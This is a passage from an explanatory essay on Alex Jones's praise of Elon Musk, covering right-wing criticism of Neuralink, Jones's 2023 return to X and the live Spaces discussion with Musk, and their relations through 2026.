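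The pause letter that Musk signed in March 2023 is the only proposal that fits both accounts reasonably well. On *War Room* Jones complained about people who want an AI "arms race" and don't worry about the consequences, and a pause would at least interrupt the race. But the letter also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop voluntarily, and Jones would presumably have objected to that.

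Jones can still cite Musk because he needs him only to attest that AI is dangerous. Musk co-founded OpenAI, knew Page personally and has no obvious reason to frighten people away from a technology he sells. When Musk says that AI might end humanity, Jones can add that the people building it must know this too, and ask why they continue. Jones's answer is that they expect to live forever. Musk's more ordinary answer is that companies race because they expect their rivals to race. He has joined the race himself. Nothing in Musk's warnings favors Jones's answer over Musk's own, because saying that AI might end humanity does not imply that its builders intend it to.

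### The company Jones left out

Musk's ownership of Neuralink is the obvious difficulty with putting him on "our team". Jones neither defends nor attacks the company in his two known statements. He seems to have left it out, at least when he was praising Musk.

The omission is odd because on *War Room* Jones named the actor William Shatner and Joe Rogan among the people who attend the life-extension meetings and then "kind of sell this transhumanist idea". Rogan had given Jones some of his largest audiences. Unlike Rogan, Musk makes brain implants, and he had told Rogan that merging with AI was probably the best choice available. If Schwab had said that, Jones would surely have treated it as a confession.

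Other writers on the right pointed out the problem. In Salvo's *Chipped Hands, Chipped Heads*, written in late 2021, Joe Allen argues that treating patients is a step towards a larger goal and that Musk's "biggest bet" is on enhancing healthy people. Allen quotes Krishna Shenoy, a Stanford scientist and paid Neuralink consultant, who said that investors wouldn't touch the field "until Elon entered" and that it now had "nearly infinite resources". Shenoy opposed implants for consumers. Allen sets Musk's plans beside a passage in which Schwab wrote that implants might one day communicate "unexpressed thoughts or moods", and asks who will control what goes into the brain and monitor what comes out.

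Allen has much in common with Jones, including false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, which he calls "experimental mRNA gene therapy". But he is more careful about implants. He says he is not predicting that everyone will get a chip "like dogs", and he declines to call implants the Mark of the Beast, which people in the Book of Revelation need in order to buy or sell. He bases his case on what Musk, Schwab and several official bodies have published, so readers can check most of it.

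The Federalist's *Elon Musk’s Disturbing Dalliance With Transhumanism* appeared in April 2022, just after Musk became Twitter's largest shareholder. It credits him for calling COVID-19 lockdowns "fascist" and for supporting the Canadian truckers who protested against vaccine mandates. It then groups him with Schwab, whose book *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* describes technology that joins the physical and digital worlds. It objects on religious grounds that God made people in his image, and that someone who regards them as data to keep "running" does not properly respect them. It considers Musk's plan to join the machines to survive them "managed defeat" at best.

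The article exaggerates when it says Musk wants brain implants so that people can live forever. His main argument for them is about communicating with AI, and only weeks earlier he had told an interviewer that very long lives would be bad for society because old people seldom change their minds. His 2020 remark about downloading memories into a robot gives the claim some basis. Still, Jones could have defended Musk by pointing out that the transhumanists Jones attacks seek immortality, while Musk says he doesn't. That would have been a decent argument, though it wouldn't have answered Allen's question about who controls the device.

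The criticism continued after Musk bought Twitter. On November 30, 2022, Neuralink said it hoped to put an implant in a person within about six months, and the independent journalist Derrick Broze, in *Beyond The Hype*, accused the company of advancing a "Transhumanist agenda" and harming animals in its experiments. Jones broadcast his show with Ye on December 1.

Bannon had also criticized Neuralink. Comic Sands' *Steve Bannon Rants About Elon Musk Putting Chips In People's Brains* describes a broadcast from before the 2022 midterm elections in which he suggested that it was the most dangerous of Musk's projects and called it "totally unregulated". That was wrong, since Neuralink needed the FDA's permission to start human trials. He later made Allen his program's transhumanism editor. By the time Jones told *War Room* that Musk was joining the team, Bannon had publicly asked where putting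 chips into human brains would lead, but he doesn't ask Jones about it in the excerpt that Media Matters published.

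## Jones's return to X in December 2023 and what he has said of Musk since

Jones told Bannon's viewers in May 2023 that Musk was joining the team, but he still could not post on Musk's platform. Musk let him back in December, then talked with him for an hour and a half in front of a live audience.

### From the ban to the poll

Twitter banned Jones and Infowars in September 2018, citing "abusive behavior". Jones had confronted the CNN reporter Oliver Darcy, told him he had "the eyes of a rat", and posted the video. According to The Daily Beast's *Alex Jones Responds to X Return in Shameless Chat With Elon Musk*, the confrontation prompted the ban after months of pressure on Twitter, and several other platforms had already removed him.

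Sandy Hook became the reason for keeping Jones off the platform only under Musk. In November 2022 Musk wrote that his first child had died in his arms, which his first wife disputed, and that he had "no mercy" for anyone who used the deaths of children for gain, politics or fame. Jones had already admitted in court that August that the shooting was real, so he had nothing new to admit when Musk changed his mind a year later.

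Musk softened his position on Jones's ban before he asked for anyone else's opinion. Gizmodo places the change in the run-up to Tucker Carlson's interview with Jones, when Musk wrote that permanent bans should be rare on a platform meant to be "the global town square". Carlson had lost his Fox News show that April and now published on X, where he released the 90-minute interview on December 7. In it, Jones repeated his supporters' taunt that a free-speech absolutist should reinstate him, but said he understood that Musk had to "go through a process" first. By the following week, the interview had 16 million views on X, according to VICE News. The Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors extremists and counts Jones among them, complained that Carlson had nodded along and made Jones look milder than he is.

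Jones also told Carlson that the government was putting electromagnetically activated "smart dust" in people's food. Engineers use that term for tiny wireless sensors, but there is no evidence that anyone feeds them to the public. The nearest thing in brain research is "neural dust", sensors small enough to sit beside a nerve. One of its inventors, Dongjin Seo, later co-founded Neuralink, but there is no sign that Jones used this link between his claim and Musk's company.

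On Saturday, December 9, Musk asked X users whether to reinstate Jones. Nearly two million accounts voted, about 70 percent of them in favor. Early Sunday, Musk wrote that the people had spoken, and Jones's posts were visible again a few hours later, according to PBS NewsHour's *Elon Musk restores conspiracy theorist Alex Jones' X account, reversing Twitter's ban* (2023). One of the first posts Jones shared was by the influencer Andrew Tate, who called Musk a hero and urged people to swear at a globalist.

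Musk gave free speech as his reason. When a user wrote that permanent bans were incompatible with it, Musk replied that this was hard to disagree with. He expected X users to correct Jones's errors quickly through Community Notes, which lets them attach corrections to posts. He also wrote that he vehemently disagreed with Jones about Sandy Hook and that bringing him back would hurt X financially, but that principles mattered more than money.

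Critics doubted that Musk had reinstated Jones mainly on principle. Hetzner (2023), in *Elon Musk says he's prepared to go to prison*, noted that Disney, Walmart and other large advertisers had recently left X and argued that Musk needed all the traffic he could get. In TheWrap's *Alex Jones Is Back on X, But It's a 'Sinking Ship'*, Nandini Jammi, an activist who had worked to get Jones off several platforms, called the decision another insult to advertisers. Sherrilyn Ifill, a former president of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, left X over the decision and wrote that Jones had desecrated the memory of murdered children.

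Musk could have made the same free-speech argument in November 2022, when he polled users about reinstating Trump but refused to reinstate Jones and held no poll on him. Ten days before the Jones poll in December 2023, he had told advertisers, with an expletive, to go away, so he had less to lose by then. The poll result doesn't settle much, because anyone with an account could vote and Musk's followers were the most likely to see it.

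### The live discussion of December 10

That Sunday the entrepreneur Mario Nawfal hosted a discussion on Spaces, X's live audio feature. It ran for nearly three hours, and Musk stayed for about half of it. The other speakers included Vivek Ramaswamy, then running for the Republican presidential nomination; Michael Flynn, Trump's former national security adviser; the congressman Matt Gaetz; the activists Laura Loomer and Jack Posobiec; the investor Jason Calacanis; and Tate, who was facing rape and human trafficking charges in Romania.

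Musk said he had to get "the whole Sandy Hook thing" out of the way. He told Jones that denying the murders of children was "not cool, at all" and asked him exactly what he had said. Jones replied that professors and former school safety officials had called the shooting a drill and that he had "simply covered them". He said that he did believe it had happened, that he hadn't understood how powerful he was, and that he apologized if his commentary had hurt people's feelings. He denied sending anyone to the families' homes and blamed his court losses on a judge he described as politically motivated.

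The central part of this answer was false. In January 2015 Jones had told his audience, as his own view, that the shooting was fake and used actors. Judges in Texas and Connecticut ruled against him by default because he kept failing to hand over evidence. Kastrenakes notes in *Elon Musk unbans conspiracy theorist Alex Jones and hosts interview with him* that court records would have answered Musk's question, but Musk instead let Jones rewrite the story. When Calacanis asked about Sandy Hook again, Jones said he wasn't going to "live in Groundhog Day", and Musk agreed that Jones had already answered.

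Jones spent much of the remaining time praising his host. He insisted that he was not flattering Musk, then said, "Elon, you've got big ones, man, on every front." He compared the press's treatment of Musk with his own, saying that reporters take one little thing, twist it and then demand an apology. Musk had reason to welcome the comparison, since less than a month earlier he had lost advertisers by endorsing an antisemitic conspiracy theory in a reply on X.

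Hetzner reports that Jones said intelligence agencies were trying to poison Trump and that Musk was probably next. Jones told Musk to watch for radioactive isotopes in his food and said the plotters "don't want to turn us into martyrs". By saying "us", Jones included Musk among the elite's targets, as he has always included himself. Musk answered that he was not afraid to die. He also said he was prepared to go to prison if he thought a government agency was breaking the law in its demands on X.

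None of the published accounts of the discussion mentions Neuralink, xAI or Musk's warnings about AI. The closest they come is Jones's suggestion that some of the remarks behind his ban might have been deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people. That was a poor excuse, since he had posted the Darcy video himself. AI may have come up, because reporters were mostly listening for Sandy Hook and recorded only a little of the three-hour discussion. Still, this is the best-documented conversation between the two men, and nobody reported Jones asking Musk about brain implants.

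They did discuss some of Jones's usual subjects, and Kastrenakes mentions globalists, world government and social credit scores. Know Your Meme's *Alex Jones Contentiously Returns To Twitter* (2023) says that Jones and Musk were discussing depopulation when listeners heard Ramaswamy urinating. Musk and Jones usually mean different things by depopulation. Musk worries that people are having too few children, whereas Jones says the elite intends to kill most of humanity.

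Estimates of the audience vary because they measure different things. One contemporary report put the live audience at more than 60,000 and TheWrap put it at 110,000, but the number of people listening to a Space changes as they come and go. X's count of 7.5 million is a running total that includes people who listened only briefly or played the recording later. TheWrap compared its figure with the 374,000 viewers CNN had drawn in the same hour a week earlier. By that comparison, Jones and Musk had a little under a third of CNN's audience, which is a lot for a live conversation on a phone app.

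### Jones on Musk from 2024 to 2026

*Elon Musk says the first human has received an implant from Neuralink* (Grantham-Philips and Ungar, 2024) reported Musk's announcement on X on January 29, 2024, that the first person had received a Neuralink brain implant the day before. Jones had been back on X for seven weeks, and for years he had told his audience that the elite wanted to put machines into people. No response by Jones is known. He may well have given one on air, but any attack on Musk over the implant drew less notice than his earlier praise had.

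Jones is also not known to have said anything about xAI or its chatbot, Grok. Grok is built into X, so Jones's followers can consult it under his posts. In March 2025 xAI bought X, which made an AI company the owner of the platform where Jones reaches much of his audience. The purchase closely fits his story that the elite use AI to track people's opinions.

According to Knowledge Fight's *#960* (2024), Jones released a special report on August 31, 2024, in which he confrontationally interviewed ChatGPT, a rival to Musk's Grok. The podcast's hosts called it the best idea of his recent career. Their short description does not mention merging with machines or controlling people, so the interview can't be counted as evidence on either. Musk had refiled a lawsuit that month against OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Jones may have chosen ChatGPT with that in mind, but its being the best-known chatbot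 in the world was reason enough. ChatGPT's answers would be weak evidence of anyone's plans, because a persistent questioner can often push a chatbot into agreeing.

Musk's company gave Jones some practical help that autumn. In November 2024 the satirical newspaper The Onion won a bankruptcy auction for Infowars, and the sale was supposed to include its social media accounts. X's lawyers objected, telling the court that X owns the accounts on its service, that users have only a license, and that the trustee therefore could not sell them. X would not want accounts traded without its consent, whoever the user was. But the objection would also have kept accounts with a large following from people who wanted to use them to mock Jones.

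The judge rejected that sale in December 2024 because of how the auction was run. Fortune reported that a company linked to Jones doubled its offer to $7 million the next month. The Onion eventually won, and KQED's *Why The Onion Took Over Infowars* (2026) describes the site's new role as a parody. Jones still owes most of the money. CBS News' *Texas court slashes $50 million judgment against Infowars' Alex Jones* (2026) reports that the $1.4 billion judgment in Connecticut stands.

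Meanwhile, Musk had become one of Donald Trump's closest allies. In his 2024 victory speech, Trump called Musk a new star, and he later put him in charge of cutting federal spending, according to a timeline from Michigan Public (2025). On June 5, 2025, the two men fell out in public over Trump's tax and spending bill. The Independent's *From Kanye West to Alex Jones* lists Jones among those who commented online, but his inclusion doesn't show whose side he took.

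Jones broke with Trump himself the following spring. In April 2026 Trump threatened that "a whole civilization will die tonight" in Iran. The Daily Beast reported that Jones called this a war crime and compared Trump to a comic-book villain. On April 9, after Trump had attacked him by name, Jones told his audience that he would now stand against a president who was becoming "more demonic, more twisted, and more sick" by the day (Media Matters, *Alex Jones responds to Trump's attack on him*, 2026). He later asked Congress to impeach Trump. Jones is not known to have attacked Musk in a comparable way.

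In June 2026, Musk promised "superhuman cybernetic abilities", along with speech for people who cannot talk, sight for people without eyes, and walking for people with paralysis, according to The News International's *Musk claims Neuralink could give humans superhuman abilities* (2026). Jones could easily support the medical promises, but since *Endgame* he has accused the elite of wanting superhuman abilities. No response from him to these promises is known either.

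### Why Jones praises Musk

Jones may praise Musk because he agrees with him about AI and the globalists, because he likes Musk's politics, or because he wants an audience and is grateful to have one. He may have all of these motives.

Jones's May 2023 remark about Musk and the globalist future is the best evidence that the two agree, because Musk had not yet let him back on X and Jones was not repaying a favor. Their December discussion of world government is weaker evidence. There is little evidence that they agree about AI. Jones's praise came years after Musk's first warnings, and none of his recorded comments on Musk since December 2023 mention them. There is also no sign that Jones has reconciled his admiration for Musk with Neuralink and Grok.

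Shared politics fits the dates better. Musk announced in May 2022 that he would vote Republican, began attacking Jones's favorite targets in early 2023, and backed Trump in 2024, as Jones did. Jones probably didn't value Musk mainly as an ally of Trump, since there is no record that Musk lost his goodwill by quarreling with Trump in June 2025. Jones's own break with Trump in 2026 makes loyalty to the president an even less likely explanation. Shared enemies, such as Davos, Soros and most of the press, would explain Jones's praise of Musk regardless of Trump.

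The best-supported explanation is that Jones wanted an audience. In November 2022 he excused Musk's refusal to reinstate him and hinted that it might not be final. A year later he used Carlson's program to ask again, and when Musk gave in, Jones praised him to his face for it. TheWrap reports that Jones had about 900,000 followers when Twitter banned him and 1.8 million within days of his return, although The Daily Beast puts the earlier number at 1.5 million, which would make the gain much smaller. One media scholar told TheWrap that Jones's reach would be muted because so many people were leaving X. Yet The Daily Beast describes a later broadcast on X, about Trump and a possible war with Iran, that drew more than 100,000 live listeners, roughly as many as the discussion with Musk. Jones needs that audience more now that The Onion controls Infowars.

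Hope of getting back on the platform could explain what Jones said in May 2023, but gratitude can't, because Musk had given him nothing but a public refusal. Jones also gave Carlson credit for his return. The day after the live discussion, he said Carlson's interview had freed him, writing, "Tucker broke the Matrix!" His attacks on Trump show that he will sometimes turn on a powerful friend, whatever the consequences. Turning on Musk would carry a different risk, because Musk controls the platform where Jones publishes those attacks.

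The timing does not show whether Jones praised Musk because he wanted an audience or because he sympathized with Musk's politics, since Musk agreed to buy Twitter in April 2022 and declared his support for the Republicans the next month. Praise from before that April would show that Jones admired Musk before he could hope for Musk to restore his account, but none is known.
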